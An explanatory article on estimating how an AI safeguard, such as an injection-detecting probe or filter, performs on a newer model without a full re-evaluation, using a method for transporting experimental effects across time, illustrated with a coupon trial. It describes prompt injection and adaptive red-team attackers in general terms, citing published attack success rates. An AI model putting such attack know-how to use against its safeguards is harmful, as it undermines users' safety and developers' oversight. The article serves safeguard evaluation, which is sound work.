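# Estimating how a safeguard performs on a later AI model without repeating the full evaluation

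## A safeguard tested on one model and needed on the next

A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure a developer takes to reduce how often an AI model does harmful things. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a probe that checks the model's input for signs of an attack. Others change the model itself, such as extra training to refuse harmful requests. To find out how well a safeguard works, the developer attacks the model with and without it and compares how often the attacks succeed. Strictly, the result holds only for the model tested, and developers release new models every few weeks.

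Suppose a developer tests a filter on its current model and finds that it reduces the share of attack attempts that succeed from 10% to 3%. A few weeks later, the developer releases a new model with the same filter, and a customer, a regulator or the company's own safety staff ask how well the filter works on the new model. Someone has to answer, although nobody has tested the filter on that model yet.

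The numbers are invented but ordinary. With each new Claude model, Anthropic publishes a "system card", a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out eight weeks earlier. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads while it works, such as an email it has to summarise. In a coding test with extended thinking switched on, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without probes, and 2.09% succeeded when probes checked the material first. The success rate with probes was therefore about 30% of the rate without them, as in the invented case.

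### What goes into a safeguard evaluation

The developer first needs attacks to run against the model, and the simplest source is a fixed list of prompts. To test malicious use of its coding agent, Anthropic keeps 61 requests that break its usage policy (such as requests for malware or software for spying on someone) and 61 that are sensitive but permitted. It runs each request ten times, for a total of 1,220 tests. The permitted requests matter because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the prohibited ones.

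A model can do well against a fixed list of familiar attacks and still fall to new ones. Anthropic therefore tests for prompt injection with adaptive attackers, which refine their attacks according to what has worked. The Opus 4.8 figures come from tests with Shade, an adaptive attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade had already refined its attacks on an earlier set of models, and was then allowed 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

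Next comes a grader, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. This can be a person, another model with a scoring guide, or plain code. In Anthropic's browser tests a program inside the simulated environment checks whether the injection worked. Adding up the verdicts sounds like the easy part, but there is a choice in it that moves the answer a good deal. Counted by attempts, the probes left 30% of the successes against Opus 4.8. Counted by scenarios, where a scenario is lost if even one of the 200 attempts gets through, the losses went from 23 of 40 to 15 of 40, which leaves 65%. Both are attack success rates, so the term means little until one says which. (The 10% and 3% of the invented case are shares of attempts.)

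Then the developer runs the full evaluation with the safeguard on and again with it off. The "off" condition can be artificial. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product in which the model can operate a browser, never runs without its injection probes in real use, and Anthropic removed them only for the comparison. The comparison is still worth publishing. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, much of which applies to other tests. They want developers to state the exact model version, the mitigations active during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty, and any results under alternative conditions. They also warn about reports that give results only for models with safeguards already in place, since such a model can look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way around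 them. Without a result for the unprotected model, there is also no measured effect of the safeguard to carry over to the next release.

How to test a model without a safeguard depends on where the safeguard sits. A developer can switch off a filter, but refusal training is part of the model, so the comparison needs another version of the model that had less of that training or none. Developers call this a "helpful-only" version. Anthropic describes it in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having reduced harmlessness training. These are not quite the same, so anyone using such a version for comparison needs to know which it is.

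A helpful-only model is usually used to show what a model could do for a bad actor if it didn't refuse. On a simulated social media campaign to reduce turnout for a candidate, the helpful-only Opus 5 had a median score of 23.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused the task. For the 7.03% figure for Opus 4.8, by contrast, Anthropic removed only the additional safeguards and left the model's own training in place.

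### How often the question comes up

The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and, for the February launches, from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps.

| Launch in 2026 | Model | Days since previous launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | – |
| 17 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview (by invitation) | 49 |
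| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 |

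That is thirteen launches in about nine months, with a median gap of three weeks. These figures overstate the turnover a little, because the names are separate product lines and a new Haiku, the small cheap model, does not replace an Opus. But the Opus line alone had five releases, six to ten weeks apart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the paired names, Fable and Mythos, refer to one underlying model, and that Fable is the version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, open to everyone.

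Safeguards move along this sequence from model to model, so a safeguard is often older than the model it is used with. Opus 5 launched with Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, except that Opus 5 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 came with the safeguards the company had developed for its most capable models.

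Anthropic does retest its safeguards on new models. It ran largely the same suite of agent safety tests on Opus 5 as on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and it published injection results for old and new models side by side, with and without safeguards. Those figures are useful for checking any shortcut. However, some results were missing when Opus 5 came out. Earlier cards had included results from a live bug bounty, in which people attack the newest model for rewards, but Anthropic was still setting up that bounty for Opus 5.

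The tests also change. Anthropic has dropped one injection benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, and it substantially rebuilt the influence-campaign test for Opus 5. So an old figure can come from a test that the developer no longer runs.

### The vocabulary of experiments

Statisticians call each condition in a comparison an arm. The filter example has a protected arm, with a 3% failure rate, and an unprotected arm, with a 10% failure rate. In a medical trial, experimenters use random assignment, meaning that something like a coin toss decides whether each patient gets the drug. The two groups then differ only by luck and by the drug. A developer could also toss a coin for each attack to decide whether to apply the filter.

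The idea underneath is the potential outcome. Every attack has two of them, the result it would have with the filter and the result it would have without. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, apply this way of thinking to engineering choices in language models generally, and write $Y(a)$ for the outcome that would follow if the system were set to choice $a$. Let $Y$ be 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, and let $a$ be 1 with the filter on and 0 with it off. The average effect of the filter is then

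$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) - Y(1)] = 0.10 - 0.03 = 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points. The risk ratio is the protected rate divided by the unprotected one, 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3, so 30% of the failures remain. Both numbers are averages over the attacks in the test, and an average can cover very different things. The filter might stop seven in ten successful attacks of every kind. Or it might stop one kind completely and miss another, with the test set happening to hold seven of the first kind for every three of the second. On the old model the two cases give the same figures. On a new model that is vulnerable to a different mix of attacks, they need not.

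A treatment must also have no hidden versions, so "filter on" has to mean the same thing in every run. If half the protected runs used a strict setting that let 1% of attacks through and the other half used a loose one that let 5% through, the average would be 3%, which matches neither setting. Statisticians include this rule in the stable unit treatment value assumption. Following it within a single test mostly takes good record-keeping. It is harder to follow between releases, because a developer can retune a filter without renaming it.

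### Why this differs from a clinical trial

A patient in a trial gets the drug or the placebo. The other potential outcome never happens, and random assignment exists to make up for that. A developer can send the same prompt to the same model twice, once with the filter and once without, and look at both results. (With an adaptive attacker the arms may share the scenario and the attacker but not every word of the attack.)

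A single pair of runs still proves little because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the developer repeats the runs and compares failure rates. Some random variation remains even then. In a computer-use test, Opus 5 without extended thinking failed in 0.39% of attempts without probes and 0.43% with them. The difference, as Anthropic points out, is one attempt in 2,800, which is too small to show that the probes did harm.

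This removes most of the concern about confounding, which is the mixing of a treatment's effect with some other difference between the groups. Confounding is a problem when working from the logs of a live system. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends the hard queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs merely because its queries were harder. A filter that ran only on suspicious accounts would look bad for the same reason. On a test bench, the developer chooses which prompts go through the filter and can send all of them through it.

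The remaining difficulty is generalising from the test results. One gap is between test attacks and real ones, because Anthropic's adaptive attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many tries at each, which real attackers mostly cannot do. The gap that matters here is between the old model and the new one, and more testing of the old model does not close it. Even a million more runs would only make the 10% and 3% figures for the old model more precise.

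Attack success rates can change a lot between models, even without the safeguard. In the coding test with extended thinking and no probes, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, but only 0.56% succeeded against Opus 5. Adding probes lowered the Opus 4.8 rate by almost five percentage points. The Opus 5 rate is too low to fall by that much, so the probes' effect, measured in percentage points, cannot be the same on both models.

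### Three possible answers

The developer with the filter could rely on the old result and assume that the filter still stops seven in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, until there is reason to doubt it. The filter is the same, and the attacks are much the same. This approach requires no new testing, so the estimate is ready on release day.

Another option is to test the new model either with or without the filter and estimate the other result by scaling. Suppose the new model fails in 4% of attempts without the filter. If the filter still leaves 30% of failures, the failure rate with it is 1.2%, a reduction of 2.8 percentage points. This approach is formally based on temporal transportation, a method published in 2026 for estimating a treatment's effect at a time when it wasn't tested. In this form, the method assumes separable effects, meaning that each average outcome is a treatment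 factor multiplied by a time factor that all treatments share. No published study appears to have applied the method to model releases, so substituting releases for time is an analogy that needs to be justified.

Such an estimate would be useful when a model's results are available only without the safeguard, which is fairly common. For example, Anthropic reports Claude models' results on one of its prompt injection benchmarks only without additional safeguards, so outsiders can't see how the models perform with them.

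The developer can instead test the new release with the filter in place, using attacks aimed at that release. This gives the failure rate that users will face, without assuming anything about how the old and new models are related. To measure the filter's effect as well, the developer has to test the new release without the filter, which means running a full evaluation for every release in the table.

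## Two ways to carry an effect across time

A trial measures what a treatment does to certain people at a certain time. Statisticians have many tools for extending the result to other people but few for extending it to another time. In *TEA-Time*, short for "transporting effects across time", Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (March 2026, revised May 2026) offer two ways to do the latter. One example is a company that tested a promotion in January and has to make decisions for March.

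In an invented example, an online shop emails a coupon to a random half of its customers in January and a plain newsletter to the rest. By the end of the month, 12% of the coupon group have bought something, compared with 10% of the newsletter group, so the coupon's effect is 2.0 percentage points. The shop wants to know what effect the coupon would have in March. It has not tested the coupon in March, but it has tested other things.

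### Why reweighting works for people but not for dates

Suppose the coupon raises purchases by 4 points among new customers and by 1 point among regulars. If a third of the customers in the trial were new, the average effect is 2.0 points. In another town, where half the customers are new, the same two effects average to 2.5 points. We can estimate this without a second trial by finding the share of customers there who are new.

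*Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues, 2020) gives the conditions under which such reweighting is valid. Besides a sound trial, it requires that people with the same measured traits respond equally, on average, in the trial and in the new population, and that every kind of person in the new population had some chance of being in the trial. The paper's motivating example is a set of 11 trials of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drug, in chronic kidney disease. The drugs helped most in patients who lost a lot of protein in their urine, and an analyst can adjust for that. But seven of the 11 trials enrolled no African American patients. If the effect differs in those patients for reasons the measured traits don't capture, those seven trials have no patients who can be reweighted to represent them.

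A date is the extreme case of this, because everyone in the January trial was shopping in January and there are no March shoppers to count more heavily. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) lists time among "contextual shifts" and explains that adjustment fails when the relevant feature of the context is the same for everyone in the experiment. *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2019) gives the example of a cash grant to farmers. The trial estimates the grant's effect given the shocks that happened to occur during the trial, but one may want to know the effect apart from those shocks.

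*From Local to Global* (2019) covers settings with enough reference contexts to make it practical to adjust for variables of the context itself. For example, a shop that had tested its coupon in forty different months could relate the coupon's effect to unemployment in each month, which it couldn't do with only one trial.

One could also assume that the effect does not change over time. Chiu and Dahabreh (2026) show in *Comparing randomized trials* that two trials can give different results even when their participants are matched on their traits, because the surrounding conditions may differ. The results will agree if, for example, those conditions do not interact with the treatment on the additive scale. In the shop's case, if March added 2 points to everybody's chance of buying, with or without a coupon, the coupon's effect would still be 2.0.

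Parikh and colleagues assume instead that a change over time multiplies the outcomes in both groups by the same factor. If customers are 20% more likely to buy in March, whatever the shop sends them, the gap between the two groups also grows by 20%.

### An outcome with two dates

For any treatment, it matters both when people receive it and when somebody measures the result. The notation $Y_{t_1}(a, t_0)$ means the outcome a person would have at time $t_1$ after receiving treatment $a$ at time $t_0$. For the shop, $Y$ is 1 if the customer buys something in month $t_1$ and 0 otherwise. A coupon emailed in January may lead to purchases in both January and March, perhaps fewer in March, and the notation distinguishes the outcomes in the two months.

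Suppose the source trial compares treatment $a$ (the coupon) with treatment $b$ (the newsletter) at times $t_0$ and $t_1$. The transported effect is the difference the same comparison would have shown in the same population if the treatment had come $\delta_0$ later and the measurement $\delta_1$ later:

$$\tau(\delta_0,\delta_1)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{t_1+\delta_1}(a,\,t_0+\delta_0)-Y_{t_1+\delta_1}(b,\,t_0+\delta_0)\,\big].$$

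With both shifts at zero, this is the effect that the trial measured, 2.0 points. "The effect in March" can mean two things. Setting both shifts to two months moves the whole trial from January to March, while setting only $\delta_1$ to two months gives the March effect of a coupon emailed in January.

### Separable effects

The central assumption is that each person's outcome is a treatment part multiplied by a time part, plus random noise:

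$$Y_{t_1}(a,t_0)=\theta_a(X)\cdot\Lambda(t_0,t_1)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $X$ stands for the person's measured traits. The treatment part $\theta_a(X)$ can vary by person and treatment but not over time. The time part $\Lambda(t_0,t_1)$ can change over time in any way but is the same for every person and treatment. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the traits and treatment. Parikh and colleagues think these assumptions are plausible when time scales everyone's outcomes by the same factor, as with seasonal demand in retail. They expect problems when outcomes hit a ceiling or floor, or when a treatment helps a group in one period and harms it in another.

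Only ratios of $\Lambda$ at different times matter, because doubling $\Lambda$ and halving every $\theta$ would leave every outcome unchanged.

A single time factor is a strong restriction. Customers may spend more in March because of the weather and less because of a tax bill, and the coupon may depend on the one while a free gift depends on the other. The general version therefore allows $R$ factors:

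$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{t_1}(a,t_0)\mid X\big]=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\theta_a^{(r)}(X)\,\Lambda^{(r)}(t_0,t_1).$$

All treatments still share the same factors, but the strength of each factor's effect now varies by treatment. Adding factors makes the assumption more plausible but also much more demanding to use, as we will see with the replicated-trial design.

### From the source effect to the transported one

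With one factor, the rest is short. Write $\Lambda_S$ for the time part at the source dates and $\Lambda_T$ for the time part at the target dates. Let $\bar\theta_{ab}$ be the average of $\theta_a(X)-\theta_b(X)$ over the trial's population. Subtracting one arm's average from the other's removes the noise and leaves

$$\tau(0,0)=\bar\theta_{ab}\,\Lambda_S,\qquad \tau(\delta_0,\delta_1)=\bar\theta_{ab}\,\Lambda_T.$$

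Dividing the second equation by the first cancels $\bar\theta_{ab}$, so

$$\tau(\delta_0,\delta_1)=\tau(0,0)\cdot\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{\Lambda_T}{\Lambda_S}.$$

The transported effect is the source effect times the temporal ratio $\rho$. The January trial provides the source effect, 2.0, but no information about $\rho$, which has to come from an anchor, something the shop observed in both months.

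### The replicated-trial design

The anchor can be another comparison. Suppose the shop also tests a free-delivery offer against the newsletter, in both January and March. In January, 11% of the free-delivery group buy, compared with 10% of the newsletter group, an effect of 1.0 percentage point. In March the rates are 13.5% and 12%, an effect of 1.5 points.

Call the two anchor treatments $c$ and $d$. By the same algebra as before, their effect is $\bar\theta_{cd}\Lambda_S$ in January and $\bar\theta_{cd}\Lambda_T$ in March, and the ratio of the two is

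$$\frac{\tau_{cd}^{\,T}}{\tau_{cd}^{\,S}}=\frac{\bar\theta_{cd}\,\Lambda_T}{\bar\theta_{cd}\,\Lambda_S}=\rho .$$

For the shop, $\rho = 1.5/1.0 = 1.5$, so the coupon's transported effect is $2.0 \times 1.5 = 3.0$ points. The anchor's January effect must be nonzero because the calculation divides by it.

$\Lambda$ can depend on its two dates in any way, provided the anchor trials share the dates of the source and target. For example, if responses fade with the time since the email, they fade in the anchor trials too. The differences between arms must be separable, but the outcomes themselves need not be, because anything that time adds equally to every arm cancels when one arm is subtracted from another.

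With $R$ factors the shop needs $R$ different anchor comparisons, each tested at $R$ source dates and again at the target date, and it needs the coupon's effect at all $R$ source dates as well. For two factors the data might look like this, in percentage points:

| Effect compared with the newsletter | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Free gift | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
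| Coupon | 2.0 | 2.5 | not tested |

The general formula involves inverting a matrix, but what it does is simple enough. It finds the mix of anchors that reproduces the coupon's effects at the source dates and applies the same mix at the target date. In this table the coupon's effect equals free delivery plus free gift in both January and February, so the March estimate is $1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3$ points. (Economists do something similar in the method called synthetic control, where the mix consists of untreated regions. Here it consists of other treatments.)

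With the table's numbers, scaling by free delivery alone gives 3.0 if the shop starts from January and $2.5 \times 1.5/2.0 \approx 1.9$ if it starts from February. If there were a single shared factor, the two estimates would agree apart from noise, so the gap is a reason to doubt the one-factor answer. The shop would have missed this gap if it had tested only in January.

The anchors must also respond to the factors in different proportions. Two offers that always rise and fall together count as one anchor, and two that nearly do so make the estimate very unstable.

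### The common-arm design

Repeating a comparison is demanding, and many organisations never test the same pair of treatments twice. But they usually have one arm that recurs across tests, most often the control. The second design uses the average outcome in that arm instead of an effect.

It needs one more restriction, which is that the time part depends only on when the outcome is measured and not on when people received the treatment: $\Lambda(t_0,t_1)=\Lambda(t_1)$. The average outcome in arm $c$ is then $\bar\theta_c\,\Lambda(t_1)$, where $\bar\theta_c$ is the population average of $\theta_c(X)$, and

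$$\frac{\bar\mu_c^{\,T}}{\bar\mu_c^{\,S}}=\frac{\bar\theta_c\,\Lambda(t_1+\delta_1)}{\bar\theta_c\,\Lambda(t_1)}=\rho,$$

with $\bar\mu_c$ for the arm's mean. The newsletter group's purchase rate went from 10% in January to 12% in March. So $\rho = 1.2$, and the coupon's transported effect is $2.0 \times 1.2 = 2.4$ points.

When the anchor is the source trial's own control arm, as here, the calculation amounts to assuming that the ratio between the two arms stays fixed. Coupon customers bought at 1.2 times the newsletter rate in January. The newsletter rate in March is 12%, so coupon customers should buy at $1.2 \times 12\% = 14.4\%$, which is 2.4 percentage points higher. The same arithmetic turned a 4% failure rate into 1.2% in the filter example.

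The extra restriction rules out effects that fade after treatment. Suppose responses to any email halve each month after it is sent, and the shop's only March figure for the newsletter comes from customers who received it in February. That figure would be 6% instead of 12%, so the ratio would be 0.6 and the transported effect 1.2 points, half the correct value. The error comes from comparing a fresh email with a month-old one. If the gap between sending and counting is the same in both months, the fading cancels. The risk is greatest when someone builds the anchor from old trials with different schedules.

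This kind of fading shrinks the whole outcome, including the newsletter group's. It may be more natural for only the coupon's extra sales to fade while ordinary purchases continue. The arms then no longer share a time factor, so separability itself fails.

The shop's two answers, 3.0 and 2.4, would be the same if every assumption held exactly and the samples were huge. They could differ if, for example, 6 points of every group's purchase rate are standing orders, which do not vary with the season, and the rest is seasonal. The newsletter's 10% in January is then 6 fixed points and 4 seasonal ones. If the seasonal part grows by half by March, the newsletter's rate becomes $6+6$, or 12%. Free delivery goes from $6+5$ to $6+7.5$, which matches its 13.5%. The coupon goes from $6+6$ to $6+9$, or 15%, so the true March effect is 3.0. The replicated-trial design gives the right answer because the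 standing orders cancel. The common-arm design gives too low an answer because it averages the seasonal part, which grew by half, with the standing orders, which did not grow.

Couriers might just as easily raise their prices in March, which would make free delivery more attractive for a reason unrelated to coupons. Then 1.5 would be the wrong ratio, and 2.4 might be closer. We can't tell from the five purchase rates which explanation is right.

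### Why means give steadier ratios

The common-arm design's one large advantage is its precision. Suppose each group has 10,000 customers. The table gives each estimate with its standard error, which is the typical size of its random error.

| Anchor | January | March | Temporal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter purchase rate | 10% ± 0.30 | 12% ± 0.32 | 1.2 ± 0.05 |
| Free-delivery effect, in points | 1.0 ± 0.43 | 1.5 ± 0.47 | 1.5 ± 0.8 |

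The relative error of a ratio of two independent estimates is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared relative errors. The newsletter rate of 10% has a relative error of 3%. An effect is the difference between two such rates, so it has the random error of both. It is also much smaller than either rate, which makes its relative error larger. The free-delivery effect has a relative error of 43% in January and 31% in March, and the ratio of the two has a relative error of about 54%. To reduce that to the 4% of the newsletter ratio, the shop would need around 175 times as many customers in the free-delivery trials. Parikh and colleagues find the same advantage in their simulations.

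The error in the source effect comes on top. When source trial and anchor involve separate groups of people, the variance of the transported effect is approximately

$$\rho^2\,V_\tau+\tau^2\,V_\rho,$$

where $V_\tau$ is the variance of the source effect $\tau$ and $V_\rho$ that of the temporal ratio. The coupon's January effect has a standard error of 0.44 points. Putting everything together gives 2.4 ± 0.54 for the common-arm design and 3.0 ± 1.7 for the replicated-trial design. In the first case nearly all the uncertainty comes from the original January trial, so more newsletter data would hardly help.

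If the shop uses the coupon trial's own newsletter group as the January anchor, the same random error affects both the estimated coupon effect and the estimated growth from January to March. A newsletter rate that is low by chance makes both look larger. The standard error is then 0.59, and a formula that treats the two estimates as unrelated understates it. Parikh and colleagues recommend a variance estimate that accounts for the overlap automatically.

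They also refine the estimates. Plain averages would be enough for the shop, but adjusting for customers' traits can reduce the noise. Their estimators combine a model of the outcome with a model of who was in which trial and which arm. They are "doubly robust", meaning that in large samples they are correct if either model is. In a randomised trial, the experimenter already knows much of the second model, because the chance of assignment to each arm is known. With several anchor arms, the method averages the ratios and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

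### What else has to hold

Both designs compare groups of people at different times and attribute the whole change to time. The population must therefore be stable, with the same mix of traits among customers in the January and March trials. If the shop attracted many new customers in February, and new customers buy more, the newsletter rate rises for a reason unrelated to the season, and the temporal ratio includes that increase.

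After adjusting for measured traits, the timing of a trial must also be unrelated to the results people expected from it. Marketing departments don't choose their dates at random. If the shop repeats free delivery in March because its managers expect customers to want it then, part of the growth in the anchor's effect comes from the managers' good judgement about timing, and the coupon won't share that part.

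The rule against hidden versions of a treatment also applies between the two dates. The remaining requirements are technical. Every arm needs a reasonable number of people of each kind. The anchor's source value must also be clearly different from zero, because an anchor effect of 0.1 ± 0.4 points could produce almost any ratio.

### Why some link between treatments is unavoidable

Parikh and colleagues prove that separability or a similar assumption is necessary. Suppose nobody has tested the coupon in March, and nothing links its behaviour to that of other treatments. Then two possible worlds could agree on every observation the shop has made and differ only in the coupon's March purchase rate, so no analysis of the data can distinguish them. If the outcome has no limits, the March effect could be any number. A purchase rate must lie between 0 and 100%, so if the newsletter's rate is known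 to be 12%, the effect could be anything from −12 to +88 percentage points.

Assuming that rates change gradually narrows the range but doesn't produce an estimate. If the shop assumes that no group's rate moves by more than 3 points between January and March, the coupon's rate in March lies between 9% and 15%, and its effect between −3 and +3 points. In general, the interval is $2L\Delta$ wide, where $L$ is the fastest change allowed and $\Delta$ is the distance in time to the nearest test of the coupon. But this assumption relates the coupon's rate in March only to its rate in January. A shared time factor would also relate it to what else happened in March.

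Both designs therefore always require anchor data from the target date, so neither is a forecast. In February the shop cannot use them to predict March, however many earlier trials it has, because the numerator of the temporal ratio is a March quantity. If the shop has tested both the coupon and the newsletter in March, even in separate trials on the same population, it can subtract one rate from the other and does not need transport.

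### Comparing several anchor arms

Nobody can check separability for the untested treatment at the target date, but an analyst with several anchor arms can check part of what the common-arm design assumes. If the time part is common to all arms and depends only on the date of measurement, every arm must give the same ratio apart from noise. With $m$ arms there are $m-1$ independent comparisons, and the test statistic adds up the squared disagreements, each scaled by its expected size. If the assumption holds, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom in large samples. For two independent arms it is

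$$Q=\frac{(\hat\rho_1-\hat\rho_2)^2}{\mathrm{se}_1^2+\mathrm{se}_2^2},$$

and a value above 3.84 would lead to rejection at the usual 5% level.

The shop can run this test. The newsletter arm went from 10% to 12%, a ratio of 1.20, and the free-delivery arm from 11% to 13.5%, a ratio of 1.23. Each ratio has a standard error of about 0.05, which makes $Q$ about 0.16, far too small to reject the assumption. But in the standing-orders example, which has these same numbers, the assumption is false and the common-arm estimate is too low by a fifth. The arms differ little in their averages, so even a large difference in how the effects grew barely changes the ratios. Parikh and colleagues warn that passing the test does not validate the assumption. The test also misses any disturbance that changes all the anchor arms alike but not the target treatment, or changes the target treatment but not the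 anchor arms.

They also suggest that anyone with several anchor comparisons run the replicated-trial design with each one separately and check whether the estimates agree. A large gap between the two designs' estimates, like the shop's 3.0 and 2.4, is another sign of a problem, although the shop's standard errors are large enough that its gap could be due to chance.

### How much error the conclusion can absorb

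Since nobody can fully test the assumption, one can ask how badly it would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Parikh and colleagues add a term to the one-factor model,

$$Y_{t_1}(a,t_0)=\theta_a(X)\,\Lambda(t_0,t_1)+\Gamma_a(X,t_0,t_1)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\Gamma_a$ is whatever part of the outcome does not fit the multiplicative pattern. Let $\gamma$ be the largest size that $\Gamma_a$ reaches for any treatment, person or date. In an arm's average the misfit is then at most $\gamma$, and in a difference between two arms at most $2\gamma$.

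Write $G_{ab}$ for the misfit in the target comparison and $G_{cd}$ for the misfit in the anchor comparison, with $S$ and $T$ marking source and target dates. For small misfits, the bias of the replicated-trial estimate is approximately

$$\rho\,G_{ab}^{S}-G_{ab}^{T}+\frac{\bar\theta_{ab}}{\bar\theta_{cd}}\big(G_{cd}^{T}-\rho\,G_{cd}^{S}\big).$$

In the worst case each $G$ has size $2\gamma$ and the sign that does most damage. That gives the bound

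$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;2\gamma\,(1+|\rho|)\left(1+\frac{|\bar\theta_{ab}|}{|\bar\theta_{cd}|}\right).$$

The fraction compares the size of the effect being transported with the size of the anchor's effect, and the analyst can estimate it from the source trials. With the anchor's target data, the analyst can also estimate $\rho$. Only $\gamma$ requires judgement. The bound grows when the temporal ratio is large and when the anchor's effect is small relative to the effect being transported.

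For the coupon, $\rho$ is 1.5 and the fraction is $2.0/1.0 = 2$, so the bound is $2\gamma \times 2.5 \times 3 = 15\gamma$. A misfit of 0.2 points could then account for the entire estimate of 3.0. For the common-arm design the corresponding bound is

$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\gamma\,(1+|\rho|)\left(2+\frac{|\bar\theta_{ab}|}{|\bar\theta_{c}|}\right),$$

with the anchor arm's mean in the denominator in place of an effect. The fraction is only $2.0/10 = 0.2$, so the bound is $1.0 \times \gamma \times 2.2 \times 2.2$, or about $4.8\gamma$, and it takes a misfit of 0.5 points to account for the 2.4.

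The analyst widens the ordinary confidence interval by the bound, increasing $\gamma$ until the interval reaches zero. This value of $\gamma$ is the breakdown value. With 10,000 customers per group, the lower end of the common-arm interval is 1.3 points above zero, and the breakdown value is about 0.28 points. The replicated-trial interval already includes zero before it is widened, so its breakdown value is 0. Even if separability held perfectly, the shop could not have concluded from that interval that the coupon works in March.

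The common-arm design's breakdown value is higher partly because its confidence interval is narrow, and a narrow interval can miss the true value, so the higher breakdown value doesn't prove that the design is more robust. The bound also treats every misfit as equally harmful, although one that is the same in all arms, such as the standing orders, doesn't harm the replicated-trial estimate. The breakdown value is still useful as a number to compare with experience. If the shop's purchase rates routinely change by half a point from month to month for no known reason, a conclusion that fails at 0.28 points is fragile.

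## How the two designs performed

Parikh and colleagues tested both designs on simulated trials, where they had set the true effect, and on a website's experiments with headlines. The common-arm design gave precise estimates, but some were badly wrong. The replicated-trial design looked better in most of the results, but largely because its anchor was the same comparison whose effect it had to estimate.

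### Simulations in which every assumption holds

In the simulation, the average treatment part is 2.15 for the control, 3.25 for treatment 1 and 2.70 for treatment 2. The shared time factor follows a twelve-period seasonal cycle and equals 1.3 in period 3 and 0.7 in period 9. The treatment parts of treatment 1 and the control differ by 1.10 on average, so a trial comparing them in period 3 gives an average effect of $1.10 \times 1.3 = 1.43$. The task is to estimate the same effect in period 9, where its true value is $1.10 \times 0.7 = 0.77$.

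Each run divides between 600 and 4,800 people equally among six trials, which supply the source effect and the anchors. Parikh and colleagues repeat each set-up 500 times and record the bias, typical error and coverage. Bias is the average error. The typical error (the root mean square) also includes random scatter. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value, so it should be about 95%. For comparison, they add an "oracle" estimate, which multiplies the source effect by the true temporal ratio and is the best anyone could do with that source trial.

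The March version of the paper has these results, with the common-arm design combining two anchor arms:

| People | Estimate | Bias | Typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Replicated-trial | +0.026 | 0.341 | 94.0% |
| 600 | Common-arm | −0.013 | 0.158 | 95.0% |
| 600 | Oracle | −0.010 | 0.136 | 95.2% |
| 2,400 | Replicated-trial | +0.004 | 0.143 | 96.6% |
| 2,400 | Common-arm | +0.003 | 0.071 | 98.0% |
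| 2,400 | Oracle | +0.003 | 0.061 | 98.0% |

Both designs give correct estimates on average, but the common-arm design has half the error of the other. It performs almost as well as the oracle, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the source trial, as with the coupon.

### When effects fade

The May revision added two cases in which an assumption fails. In one, every outcome shrinks by about 10% for each period between treatment and measurement. Outcomes are still separable, but the time factor depends on both dates, which the common-arm design does not allow.

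The transported effect comes out too low because the measurement schedules differ. The source trial measures the effect two periods after treatment, but the anchor arm's source measurement comes after only one. At the target date, both are measured four periods after treatment. The anchor's starting value has therefore faded one period less than it should have, which makes the ratio 0.40 instead of 0.44 and the transported effect about 0.47 instead of the true 0.52.

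With the largest sample, a bias of −0.05 lowers coverage to between 80% and 83%. A bigger sample narrows the interval without moving its centre closer to the truth, so the user sees a more precise estimate and no sign of the bias. With 600 people, the interval is wide enough that an error of 0.05 hardly matters. With 4,800, it is about a third as wide, and the bias is as large as one standard error. By the same arithmetic, fewer than half the intervals would contain the truth with four times as many people, and about 1% would with sixteen times as many.

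Comparing anchor arms would not catch this error either. The control arm and the treatment 2 arm come from the same trials, so they have the same schedule and give the same wrong ratio. In a separate simulation, the test rejected more often as fading got stronger, but Parikh and colleagues found it too conservative. With little fading, it rejected close to 0% of the time at a nominal 5% level. They suggest calibrating it by resampling the data but have not yet tried this.

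The replicated-trial design handles fading correctly, and here the success should carry over to any other anchor comparison run on the same dates.

### When each treatment has its own season

In the other added case, separability fails. Each treatment gets an extra seasonal swing of up to 0.5 in either direction, and the swings peak at different times. The source effect is now 1.18 and the true effect in period 9 is 1.02.

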